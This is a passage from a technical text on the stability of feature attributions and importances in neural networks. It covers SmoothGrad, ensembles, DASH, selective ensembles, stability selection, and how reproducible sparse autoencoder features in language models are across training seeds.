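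Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, built this objection into their measures. They trained a network with 100 hidden units to separate two rings of points. Some noisy copies of a point kept its label, although their hidden-layer outputs resembled those of the other class. The network had reached the same label in a different way, so a change in the explanation was appropriate. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compare the change in the attributions with the change inside the network or in its output. The version for outputs is

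$$\max_{x'}\frac{\bigl\lVert(\phi(x)-\phi(x'))/\phi(x)\bigr\rVert}{\max\bigl(\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert,\ \epsilon_{\min}\bigr)},$$

where $h$ is the output before conversion to probabilities, the division in the numerator is separate for each feature, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Only noisy copies with the same label count. In the ripple example, the slope changes by 182% of its original value while the output changes by 0.003, which gives a score of about 580. The change in output cannot excuse so large a change in slope. A weakness of the formula is that a feature whose attribution goes from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as a 100% change, although no reader would care.

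The version for hidden layers is less strict when a network reaches the same output by a different route. The appropriate version depends on what the explanation is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that someone debugging a network may want to see every influence on its output, including unstable ones. Someone who wants to understand what the network has learned about the world needs the influences that persist across similar inputs.

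For the loan applicant near the border, both explanations describe slopes correctly, but neither is good advice, because the slope of 7 for income no longer applies once the debt rises by 0.02. The objection is correct that the gradient is a valid measurement, but that doesn't make a slope at a single point the right thing to report to an applicant. The remedies below replace it.

### Averaging slopes over noisy copies

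Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved an image along a line so short that its two ends looked identical, and found that the slopes for one pixel fluctuated strongly along the way. Their remedy is to add random noise to the input $n$ times and average the gradients:

$$\hat\phi(x)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\eta_j),\qquad \eta_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

With enough copies, this equals the gradient of the network's average output around $x$. SmoothGrad therefore describes a blurred version of the network's function.

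In the ripple example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 changes the slope to $1 + 0.11\cos(1000x)$, which stays between 0.89 and 1.11. In the loan network, noise of 0.1 on both features changes the slopes for income and debt from 7 and 1 to 4.1 and 2.4 for the applicant just below the border, and from 1 and 4 to 3.9 and 2.6 for the one just above it. Income now ranks first for both applicants. But the network's actual slope for income is 7 at the first point and 1 at the second, and the values near 4 are weighted averages of the two.

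More noise gives more stability. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad's attributions change by at most

$$\frac{\text{largest gradient}}{2\sigma}$$

per unit of distance, so doubling the noise halves the limit. The result is for the exact average. A finite number of copies adds sampling error, and in the ripple example 50 copies leave a standard error of about 1, as large as the average slope itself. Real networks may need fewer copies, and Smilkov and colleagues saw little improvement in their maps beyond 50.

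*SmoothGrad* (2017) recommends noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range, which is four to eight times the 2.5% in the table of correlations above. At that level, the network may label some noisy copies differently, and the average then includes slopes that have little to do with the original prediction. Noise can also push pixel values outside the valid range, which happens to a black pixel in half of the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise remaining in SmoothGrad's maps to these invalid values.

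SmoothGrad makes attributions more stable. It had the lowest instability on average in tests by Agarwal and colleagues on credit, income and bail data. In the 2026 benchmark, its score on ResNet-50 was about a third of the input gradient's. The evidence that its maps are also better explanations is weaker. Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye whether the maps highlighted the object in a sample of 200 images. But if a network relies on the background, an accurate map should highlight the background instead.

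### Smoothing the network itself

Another remedy is to remove the kinks. The softplus function,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\ln\bigl(1+e^{\beta z}\bigr),$$

resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner. Its second derivative is at most $\beta/4$, so a smaller $\beta$ gives a gentler bend. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues proposed replacing every ReLU with a softplus after training, for the explanation only. This takes one pass through the network, compared with 10 to 50 for SmoothGrad. For a single unit, they proved that it gives the same result as SmoothGrad with infinitely many copies and a bell-shaped noise distribution. For deeper networks, they found only that the maps look similar.

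The predictions still come from the original network, but the explanation now describes a smoothed one. With $\beta = 1$, close to the recommended value, the loan network's slopes are about 4.0 and 2.5 on both sides of the border, but the smoothed network outputs 6.6 and the original outputs 4.5. An analyst who uses this method should check how closely the smoothed network reproduces the original network's predictions.

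Training a smoother network from the start avoids this mismatch. The three measures in the 2020 experiments were softplus units, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and a penalty on the Hessian. The Hessian penalty changes the training loss to

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_0+\zeta\sum_x\lVert H(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal L_0$ is the ordinary loss and $\zeta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the whole Hessian would take one backward pass per pixel. Dombrowski and colleagues instead multiply it by a random vector $v$ with independent entries of variance 1, because the average of $\lVert Hv\rVert^2$ equals $\lVert H\rVert^2$.

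Each measure made explanations more stable, and combining them worked best, raising the correlation for input gradients from 0.32 to 0.73. Moderate settings did not reduce accuracy much, and moderate weight decay even improved it. Accuracy fell sharply under strong weight decay and slightly when $\beta$ was below 5. It also fell when the Hessian penalty was large.

An input gradient from such a smooth network is the true slope of the network that makes the predictions. However, this is a new network that may rely on different features from the old one, so its explanations cannot justify decisions that the old one made. Its attributions also still depend on the training seed. Two smooth networks trained from different seeds can each give attributions that are stable under noise but differ between the networks, so averaging across several networks is still necessary.

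Researchers have also penalised unstable explanations directly. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trained vision transformers to give matching explanation maps for an image and its transformed copies. For ViT-B/16, the stability score between an image and its mirror image rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes fell from 93.6% to 93.3%. The maps were also better at identifying pixels that affect the prediction, so the gain in stability did not come from making them uninformative. However, mirroring changes an image much more than camera noise does, and a network's maps can be stable under one but not the other.

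## Making importances more stable

An explanation method that returned the same list for every network would pass any stability test, and the list would be worthless. Anyone choosing a remedy for instability therefore needs to check whether the importances are close to the right values as well as whether they repeat. The expected squared error combines the two:

$$E\bigl[(\hat\psi-\psi)^2\bigr]=\bigl(E[\hat\psi]-\psi\bigr)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat\psi),$$

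where $\psi$ is the correct importance and $\hat\psi$ is the estimate. Suppose the correct value is 5. A method that always returns 2 has no variance, but its squared error is 9. A method that returns 4 or 6 equally often has a variance of 1 and a squared error of 1. Retraining reveals only the variance. To find the bias, one needs a known answer, as in simulated data, or a trusted reference, such as the full-data SHAP values that exposed the K-Means backgrounds as repeatable but inaccurate.

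### Averaging importances or averaging predictions

SmoothGrad averages the slopes of one network over noisy inputs, so it doesn't address differences between networks. To reduce those differences, the analyst has to train several networks and combine them. The analyst can either average a feature's importance across the networks, or average the networks' predictions and compute the feature's importance in this combined predictor, called an ensemble.

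The two can give different answers, for example with leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO), the rise in loss after retraining a model without the feature. Suppose the true outcome for a case is 10, and two networks make the following predictions.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with the feature | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Squared error | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Prediction without the feature | 4 | 10 | 7 |
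| Squared error | 36 | 0 | 9 |
| Importance (rise in squared error) | 32 | −4 | 9 |

The average of the two networks' importances is 14, but the importance in the ensemble is 9. The gap comes from a simple identity for $B$ predictions $f_b$ with average $\bar f$:

$$\frac1B\sum_b (y-f_b)^2=(y-\bar f)^2+\frac1B\sum_b (f_b-\bar f)^2.$$

The last term measures how much the networks disagree. It is 4 with the feature and 9 without it, and the averaged importance includes the difference of 5. Training more networks would make the average more precise but would not remove this difference.

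### The case for explaining the ensemble

Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, analysed which option comes closer to the true importance, which they define as the importance in the best possible predictor for the data. A trained network predicts worse than this predictor for three reasons: its type of model may not be able to represent the best predictor, its training sample is finite, and its training involves random choices. Averaging predictions over networks trained on different resamples reduces the error from the finite sample, and averaging over seeds reduces the error from training randomness. Neither reduces the error from using the wrong type of model.

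Let $\mathcal E$ be a model's excess error, the amount by which its expected loss exceeds the ideal predictor's, and let $\mathcal E^{-j}$ be the same for a model trained without feature $j$. The error in a LOCO importance is then

$$\hat\psi_j-\psi_j=\mathcal E^{-j}-\mathcal E+\text{noise from the finite test set}.$$

Averaging importances over networks can reduce the noise, but it doesn't change the expected difference between the two excess errors. Averaging the networks' predictions makes each excess error smaller, at least when the loss is squared error and the networks differ.

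Reducing two excess errors does not always reduce the difference between them, because large errors may already have cancelled. For squared loss, Paillard and colleagues derive that the ensemble multiplies the bias by $\rho+(1-\rho)/B$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the networks' outputs and $B$ is the number of networks. With ten networks and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55, and adding more networks cannot bring it below 0.5. The derivation assumes that errors shared by all the networks are the same with and without the feature. If every network is too simple to capture the feature's effect, the ensemble will also fail to capture it.

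They tested this on three simulated datasets with 20 features and as much noise as signal, using random forests and networks with three hidden layers. They treated importances estimated from 100,000 samples as the truth. Explaining the ensemble gave smaller errors than averaging importances, both for LOCO and for SAGE, which uses the Shapley rule to divide a model's reduction in loss among the features. It also separated relevant from irrelevant features better. Averaging importances sometimes had lower variance, but its larger bias outweighed this, so an analyst who compared only the variance of the scores could have picked the less accurate method. The ensemble's ranking of the features was still more consistent across parts of the data.

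The advantage was larger when the ensemble members were trained on different samples than when they differed only in their seeds. When only the seeds differed, networks benefited more than forests, which fits the networks' greater sensitivity to starting weights.

It is harder to know which features truly matter in real data. One test used 50 genes, including ten known drivers of the cancer's subtype, from 572 breast cancer patients. The researchers shuffled the values of the other 40 genes among the patients so they carried no information. With ten networks per ensemble, explaining the ensemble ranked more of the drivers near the top than averaging the networks' importances did. The same was true for logistic regression. The shuffling also removed any correlation between the drivers and the other genes, so the test provides little evidence about near-duplicate features.

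The researchers used blood proteins to predict body mass index for 46,382 people in the UK Biobank. They narrowed 2,922 proteins down to the 50 most strongly associated with body mass index, then trained ten boosted-tree models with varied settings. The ensemble explained 62% of the variance, compared with 54% for the average member. Explaining the ensemble and averaging the members' importances both gave high importance to leptin, a hormone that fat cells release. Explaining the ensemble also singled out IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins that bind insulin-like growth factors, whereas their averaged importances were hard to distinguish from zero. Both proteins have known links to insulin and body fat, so the result is plausible. However, nobody knows the correct ranking, the models were trees rather than neural networks, and some had settings that probably made them poor predictors.

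### Methods for which the choice matters less

For integrated gradients, the two options give identical results, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The same holds for input gradients and for signed SHAP values, provided all the networks use the same background records.

Paillard and colleagues found that the ensembles predicted much better than their members, but their permutation importances were barely more accurate. They found the same for conditional feature importance, which replaces a feature's value with one that fits the other features. Both methods compare the same model's error before and after changing the feature, so the model's excess error appears in both measurements and cancels.

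For permutation importance, the cancellation works only if the model is about as accurate on shuffled records as on real ones. This condition fails for the two thermometers with a correlation of 0.99. Shuffling the first reading raises the expected squared error by 1.99 in the model with weights 1 and 0, but not at all in the model with weights 0 and 1, so the average increase is about 1.00. The combined model has weights of 0.5 and 0.5, like the true relationship, and its error rises by only 0.50. The theory for permutation importance excludes such strong dependence, and the correlations in the simulated datasets were no higher than 0.3. Explaining the ensemble may therefore help more with near-duplicate features than the benchmark suggests.

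### DASH

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging importances. Their method, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), trains $M$ models with different seeds, computes each feature's mean absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages the results. The variance of the average is proportional to $1/M$. Two interchangeable features have the same expected score, so DASH treats them as tied and gives up the complete ranking that the Attribution Impossibility rules out. With a finite number of models, the two averages will almost never be exactly equal, so the analyst still needs a rule for declaring a tie, such as the significance test described earlier.

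For features that are not interchangeable, the number of models needed depends on the gap $\Delta$ between their expected scores and the spread $\sigma$ of that gap across retrained models. To keep the chance of averaging to the wrong order at 5%, the analyst needs

$$M\ge 1.645^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\approx 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Ordering two features by importance requires 11 models when the gap between their importances is half the spread. For the perimeter and area of the largest nuclei in the Wisconsin breast cancer data, the gap was 0.15 times the spread, which requires about 120 models. With 25 models, the order of these two features still reversed in 29.8% of comparisons.

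Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating the gap and the spread from a pilot run of five models, but five is too few to size an ensemble for a close pair. With that many models, the standard error of the gap is 0.45 times the spread, so a true gap-to-spread ratio of 0.15 could easily be estimated as 0.60. The formula would then give an ensemble size of eight instead of 120.

In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, the order of correlated features reversed in 18.7% of comparisons between single models and in 3.7% between DASH averages of 25 models. Resampling the data for SHAP while keeping a single model left the rate at 18.8%, because resampling cannot remove differences between models. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) tested a fuller version of DASH that also selects models for their diversity. The stability score rose from 0.34 to 0.93 on the breast cancer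 data, but only from 0.97 to 0.98 on California house prices, where single models were already stable. A single boosted model with as many trees as the whole DASH ensemble gave the least reproducible attributions, so the gain came from the models' independence, not their total size. Most of the evidence for DASH comes from boosted trees, and networks may need a different number of models.

DASH also has the kind of bias that Paillard and colleagues describe, because it takes absolute values before averaging over models. Suppose an irrelevant feature gets a weight of 0.2 in half of a set of linear models and −0.2 in the other half. If the feature is standardised and normally distributed, its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.16 in every model, so DASH gives it 0.16 however many models there are. In the ensemble, the weights cancel and the importance is zero. An analyst can get the ensemble's result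 from the same SHAP runs by averaging each case's signed values over the models before taking absolute values.

### The Rashomon Importance Distribution

Donnelly and colleagues report a distribution of importances for each feature, because a single average hides how much the models differ. For any value $k$, they calculate the share of good models in each of many resamples in which the feature's importance is at most $k$, then average these shares. The resulting distribution shows, for example, the feature's expected importance and the range that covers the middle half of the distribution.

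The distribution is more stable than the full range of importances, which a single extreme model can widen. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains that the approach works with almost any importance measure. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) adds an interval that, with high probability, contains a variable's importance in every good model at once. If the whole interval lies above zero, every good model relies on the variable.

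Nobody can list every good neural network, but a subset may be enough. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared rankings from the best 100 trees with rankings from 10,000. The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) was at least 0.7 on 17 datasets. The single best tree was much less reliable. On another dataset, its ranking had a correlation of −0.22 with the 10,000-tree ranking, compared with 0.64 for the best 100.

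Training finds some good networks more often than others, so a distribution of feature importances computed from trained networks depends on the training procedure and may miss good networks that training rarely finds.

### Where the methods disagree

Paillard and colleagues present their result as a correction to Donnelly and colleagues, while Caraker and colleagues prove that no unbiased method estimates the average importance more precisely than DASH. These claims are compatible because the methods estimate different quantities. Suppose retraining on the thermometer data gives weights of 1 and 0 half the time, and 0 and 1 the other half. The permutation importance of either thermometer, measured as the rise in squared error, is then as follows.

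| Method | Question | Importance of either thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the ensemble | How much does the combined predictor use this feature? | 0.50 |
| Average the importances | How much does a retrained model use it on average? | 1.00 |
| Report the distribution | How much do good models differ in using it? | 0 in half of the models, 1.99 in the others |

The disagreement is over claims about the data. For these claims, the average importance across imperfect models is useful only as an estimate of a property of the data, and bias makes that estimate less accurate. Simulations by Paillard and colleagues support explaining the ensemble instead, although they tested plain averages of importances and not DASH or the full distribution. But explaining the ensemble gives only one number per feature, so a value of 0.50 for both thermometers does not show that every model in the ensemble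 ignores one of them.

### Selective ensembles

Black and colleagues combine networks into a selective ensemble, which also identifies cases where the prediction itself is unstable. It works in three steps.

1. Train $n$ networks with independent seeds, and record the label that each one gives to the case.
2. Count the votes for the two most common labels, and run a two-sided binomial test of whether both are equally likely.
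3. If the p-value is at most 0.05, return the leading label. Otherwise abstain, which means returning no label.

With ten networks, the ensemble returns a label on a vote of 9 to 1 (p = 0.02) but abstains on a vote of 8 to 2 (p = 0.11). With 20 networks, 15 votes are enough to return a label. With five, even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.06, so ensembles of five abstained on every case in the experiments.

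For any case, the test has at most a 5% chance of returning a label other than the one retrained networks give most often. The most common label can still be wrong, because a training procedure may consistently misclassify a case.

In the table, "labels differ" is again the share of test cases that the models did not all label the same way. The models here are either 24 single networks or 24 ordinary ensembles that never abstain.

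| Dataset | Labels differ, single networks | Labels differ, ordinary ensembles of 20 | Abstention, selective ensembles of 10 | Abstention, selective ensembles of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 57% | 15.5% | 29.1% | 16.5% |
| Warfarin | 10% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Adult | 9% | 2.2% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 8% | 2.1% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Seizure | 6% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 1.4% |

No two selective ensembles returned different labels for the same test case. This result excludes cases where one ensemble returned a label and another abstained, so an applicant could still receive a decision from one ensemble but not from the other.

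Abstention has the greatest drawbacks where the networks were least stable. On German Credit, ensembles of 20 that could abstain were right on 66% of applicants if abstentions count as errors, compared with 75% for ordinary ensembles. They also abstained on 20.5% of younger applicants and 13.0% of older ones. A lender would have to decide these cases another way, so younger applicants would face extra delay or scrutiny more often.

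Black and colleagues explained each label by averaging the networks' input gradients for the class that won the vote. On average across their measures, attributions from ordinary ensembles agreed about twice as well as those from single networks, and larger ensembles agreed better. Abstention raised agreement further on German Credit by removing the least stable cases from the average, without changing the attributions for the remaining applicants.

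A simple model helps to judge how many networks this takes. If each network's attributions are a shared pattern plus independent noise of similar size, and two networks' attributions have a correlation of $r$, then the averages from two ensembles of $n$ networks have a correlation of about

$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

For German Credit, where $r$ was 0.28, this predicts 0.80 with 10 networks and 0.89 with 20. Networks with unusually steep slopes would dominate the average and make the real gain smaller.

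### Averaging over a training run

Training many networks takes a lot of computation, so Gyawali and colleagues tried averaging the importances from every pass through the data in a single training run. This made the importances from five runs with different starting weights much more similar on handwritten digits, but only slightly more similar on the CIFAR-10 photographs. All the passes in a run follow from the same starting weights, so averaging over them removes fluctuations from pass to pass but not necessarily the effect of those weights.

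Including poor networks in the average can also do harm. For the Alzheimer's protein data, the network with the lowest validation loss selected 46 proteins, while the average over all passes and settings selected only eight. Gyawali and colleagues therefore tried two ways of keeping only good networks. One took the networks with the lowest loss. The other excluded those with a high loss, then sampled the rest in proportion to a statistical measure of how unusual their importances were. On the protein data, the two methods selected 60 and 61 proteins. Nobody knows which proteins are relevant, so a longer list is not necessarily better.

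Their simulated data, with 25 relevant features, give a clearer test. The network with the lowest loss found 53% of these, averaging the 500 networks with the lowest loss found 56%, and averaging 500 sampled networks found 60%. All three kept the share of false discoveries under control. These are modest gains from a search over 300 settings and 300 passes for each simulated dataset.

Uçar and Hajiramezanali (2022), in *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking*, trained ten copies of a small network that assigns an importance to each feature, then merged them into one by averaging their weights position by position. On simulated data with three informative features, the merged network ranked these three correctly in all ten repetitions, while TabNet, another network design, did so in four. Permutation importance with tree models also ranked them correctly. The merged network can have a higher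 loss than its members, and the method breaks down for deep networks, as one might expect given that the order of hidden units is arbitrary.

### Feature bagging

Another way to make an ensemble's members differ is to give each one a random subset of the features, as random forests do at every split. Ma and Sun (2026), in *Feature Bagging Provides Stability*, proved that this makes the predictions less sensitive to losing a feature. For $d$ features, they measure the sensitivity by

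$$\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}E\Bigl[\bigl(f(x)-f^{-j}(x)\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $f^{-j}$ is the predictor retrained without feature $j$. Smaller subsets give stronger guarantees, and a number of members proportional to $d$ is enough to get close to the limit.

They call this feature stability, but it concerns the predictions, not the importances. In the thermometer regression, if half of the models see only the first reading and half see only the second, each model fits a weight of about 1 to its own reading, and the ensemble's weights are about 0.5 each. With 200 examples, the standard error of each weight falls from 0.50 to about 0.04.

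If the true weights are 0.5 and 0.5, this is a large improvement. But if the true weights are 1 and 0, the ensemble still gives the two readings almost equal weights, with the same small standard error. The irrelevant thermometer would therefore look about as important as the relevant one every time the ensemble was retrained. The ensemble's expected squared error would still be only 0.5% above the minimum.

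### Stability selection

Some analysts need only a list of relevant features, without scores or an order. For them, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed running a selection method on many random halves of the data and keeping the features that it selects most often. If the method selects $q$ of $p$ features on average, and the analyst keeps those selected in more than a share $\pi$ of the halves, the expected number of false selections is at most

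$$\frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}.$$

With 1,000 genes, 20 selections per half and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is 0.5 false selections. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 raises the bound to 2. The selection method could be to train a new network and select the 20 genes with the highest importance, although the original paper demonstrated the approach with simpler models.

The bound assumes that the method selects every irrelevant feature with the same probability and that it does better than random guessing. *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (2014) also states these assumptions. Correlated data usually violate the first, because the method is much more likely to select an irrelevant gene if that gene is closely correlated with a relevant one.

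*Variable selection with error control* (2011) avoids both assumptions by repeatedly splitting the data into two non-overlapping halves. It bounds the number of final features that the method would rarely select from a random half of the data. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) applies the approach to boosting and lists tighter bounds, which assume that the distribution of selection frequencies has a regular shape. Without the original assumptions, however, the guarantee covers only repeatability, so a method that selects the same irrelevant gene from every half of the data still satisfies it.

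Interchangeable features cause the opposite error. If each run on half of the data selects one thermometer or the other, each is selected in about 50% of runs and neither reaches a threshold of 60%. The final list then leaves out temperature, although every run selected a thermometer. Counting how often the method selects at least one member of a correlated group avoids this.

### What the remedies cost

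Ten networks take about ten times as long to train as one, and some importance measures require training even more networks. LOCO for an ensemble of ten networks and 20 features requires 210 training runs, because each network needs a counterpart without each feature. With SHAP, computing the explanations can take longer than the training. Each run took about a day in the Give Me Some Credit experiment, so explaining 25 networks at that speed would take nearly a month without parallel computing.

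Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five models and adding more only while some pairs remain undecided. Across 37 datasets, they estimate that this would take 12 models on average instead of 25. They call it a practical heuristic because repeated testing raises the chance of a false conclusion above the nominal error rate.

Ties are a problem for anyone who needs to rank features. A lender that must give an applicant the main reasons for a refusal, for example, can make little use of five features tied for first place. In the simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, a method that ranked two features only when their confidence intervals did not overlap had a reversal rate of 3.1%, slightly below that of DASH. But across the correlations tested, it left nearly half of the feature pairs unranked.

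Averaged importances may also fail to describe the network in use. DASH leaves the deployed model unchanged and averages explanations from other models. If a bank's network uses only income and half of its retrained copies use only debt, both features will have importance in the average. An applicant who then pays off debt to improve their chances will not change the network's decision. For such cases, Caraker and colleagues advise reporting the average together with the deployed model's own SHAP values and a warning that those values are unstable.

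The bank could instead use the whole ensemble to make its decisions, so that an explanation of the ensemble describes the model used for the decision. It would then have to run, monitor and document many networks for every application. A second ensemble trained with new seeds would still give slightly different importances.

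## Testing features and circuits found inside language models

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the same position can hold "not" in one text and "Tuesday" in the next, so there are no fixed input columns to rank by importance. Researchers often interpret the model's internal activity instead. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers, which has 768 entries in the small version of GPT-2. Researchers look for meaningful directions in the space of these lists, or for the components of the model that carry out a particular task.

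A stability test still needs something that should stay the same while the interpretation may change. What that is depends on the interpretation.

| Interpretation | What varies | Counterpart of the stable prediction | What the test compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to each word | Seed used in fine-tuning | The label the model gives a sentence | Order of the words by importance |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | Seed or data used to train the autoencoder | How well it reconstructs the model's activity | Share of features that recur |
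| Circuit | Prompts or settings used in the search | How often the circuit gives the model's answer | Connections in common |

In the last two rows, the language model stays fixed, so its output is the same in every run. These tests are more like rerunning SHAP on one network than retraining it.

### Attention to words

Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT to judge sentiment using different random seeds. Changing the seed made the importance order of adjacent words unstable for 14.5% of pairs, but the importance ranking of all the words in a sentence changed little, with an average rank correlation of 0.96.

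Caraker and colleagues also made ten variants of DistilBERT by adding random noise to its attention weights. The noise made 88% of 59 adjacent pairs unstable and lowered the average correlation to 0.64. The words "not" and "bad" were in the less common order in 40% of the variants. They interpret the 88% as the instability across all equally good models, and the 14.5% as the part of it that ordinary training reaches. But the noise was about 20 times as large as the weight changes in fine-tuning, and they added it before the model had learned to judge sentiment, so there was no stable sentiment label to compare with the changed rankings. The 14.5% is therefore the better estimate of what retraining does.

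### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single number in a model's internal activity often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activity as a few active features from a much longer list. For activity $h$, it computes

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

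The list $z$ may have 16,384 entries, but $\sigma$ sets nearly all of them to zero. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the $k$ largest entries. A ReLU autoencoder is instead trained with a penalty on large activations. Both learn to make the reconstruction $\hat h$ close to $h$.

Each entry of $z$ is a feature, here meaning a learned direction rather than an input column. When a feature is active, it adds its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ to the reconstruction. Researchers look at the texts that activate it most and describe it, for example as "percent signs after numbers".

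### The same data with different seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders on activity from Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights.

The order of the features is arbitrary, like the order of hidden units, so Paulo and Belrose used an assignment algorithm to pair them, once by their encoder weights and once by their decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) By this rule, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their features.

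These matches are too close to be due to chance. In 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 32,768 others would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15. The 42% of features that matched therefore show real agreement, but more than half of the features had no close counterpart. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one autoencoder did not appear in any of the other eight.

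Agreement was lower for larger autoencoders and for larger values of $k$, and higher after longer training. On Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, two autoencoders with 131,000 features shared only 30% of their features. Agreement was higher between ReLU autoencoders than between TopK ones, which helps explain why earlier studies of smaller ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features shared.

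A convincing description doesn't show that a feature will recur. One feature in the first autoencoder responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted well where the feature would be active, but the feature's closest match in the second autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words.

### Reconstruction compared with feature overlap

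In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, changing only the seed. For each feature, they counted how many other runs contained a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. The table compares several autoencoder designs with 16,384 features. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the model's activity that the autoencoder reconstructs.

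| Design | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most repeatable design gave the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU reconstructed almost as well as the better TopK autoencoder and had about a third as many unstable features. The unstable share also varied by model and layer. With TopK autoencoders of this size, it was 22% in an early layer of GPT-2 and 0.5% in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B. Longer training did not eliminate unstable features on GPT-2, where their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

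In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, measuring reconstruction and feature overlap. To score reconstruction, they put the reconstructed activity back into the language model and checked how well the model still predicted the next token. One ReLU autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B preserved 99.3% of this performance when trained on 5 million tokens and 99.5% when trained on 500 million.

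The features needed far more data than the reconstruction did. After 5 million tokens, only 2% of features from a variant of TopK on the same model met Paulo and Belrose's standard for a match with the reference. That share rose to 17% after 25 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. An analyst who checked only the reconstruction would have stopped training much too early to study individual features.

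Less data is probably only part of the reason for the low overlap. Two autoencoders trained on all 500 million tokens with different seeds would also differ, so the overlap should not be compared with 100%. But two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same position in both autoencoders. This suggests that the runs started from the same weights, which would make the overlap higher than for independent runs.

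### Which features recur

The features that fail to recur matter less to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of stable features, and sets of unstable features four times as large, which more than made up for unstable features being active less than half as often. Even so, removing the unstable features barely changed the explained variance and only modestly affected the language model's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

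Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling rather than meaning. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. A typical unstable feature responded to words beginning with "Tro", while a typical stable one responded to phrases like "so as to". A feature with a small average effect can still matter, though, because someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour may care most about features that are seldom active.

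An analyst with only one autoencoder can partly predict which of its features would recur under other seeds. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did this by combining six statistics from a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the prediction ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a prediction based only on how often each feature was active. The share of stable features was about 64% for $k = 64$ and 56% for $k = 128$, but almost zero for $k = 256$. Without a few extra runs, someone using $k = 256$ might not have noticed that hardly any feature was reproducible.

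### Different descriptions of the same activity

Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up the activity, not a complete list of the features the model really uses. A small example shows how two different lists can be equally good. Suppose the activity has three dimensions. One autoencoder's features are the three axes and their opposites, and the other's are these directions and their opposites:

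$$\tfrac13(1,2,2),\qquad \tfrac13(2,1,-2),\qquad \tfrac13(2,-2,1).$$

Both sets can reconstruct every possible activity exactly, using at most three features at a time. But no feature in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so the two sets share no features under the 0.7 rule.

Sparsity can favor one set of features over the other. The activity $(1,0,0)$ needs one feature from the first set and three from the second. If the model usually uses one axis at a time, an autoencoder limited to one active feature will do better with the first set. If three features may be active, both sets work equally well. This may be one reason why agreement falls as $k$ increases.

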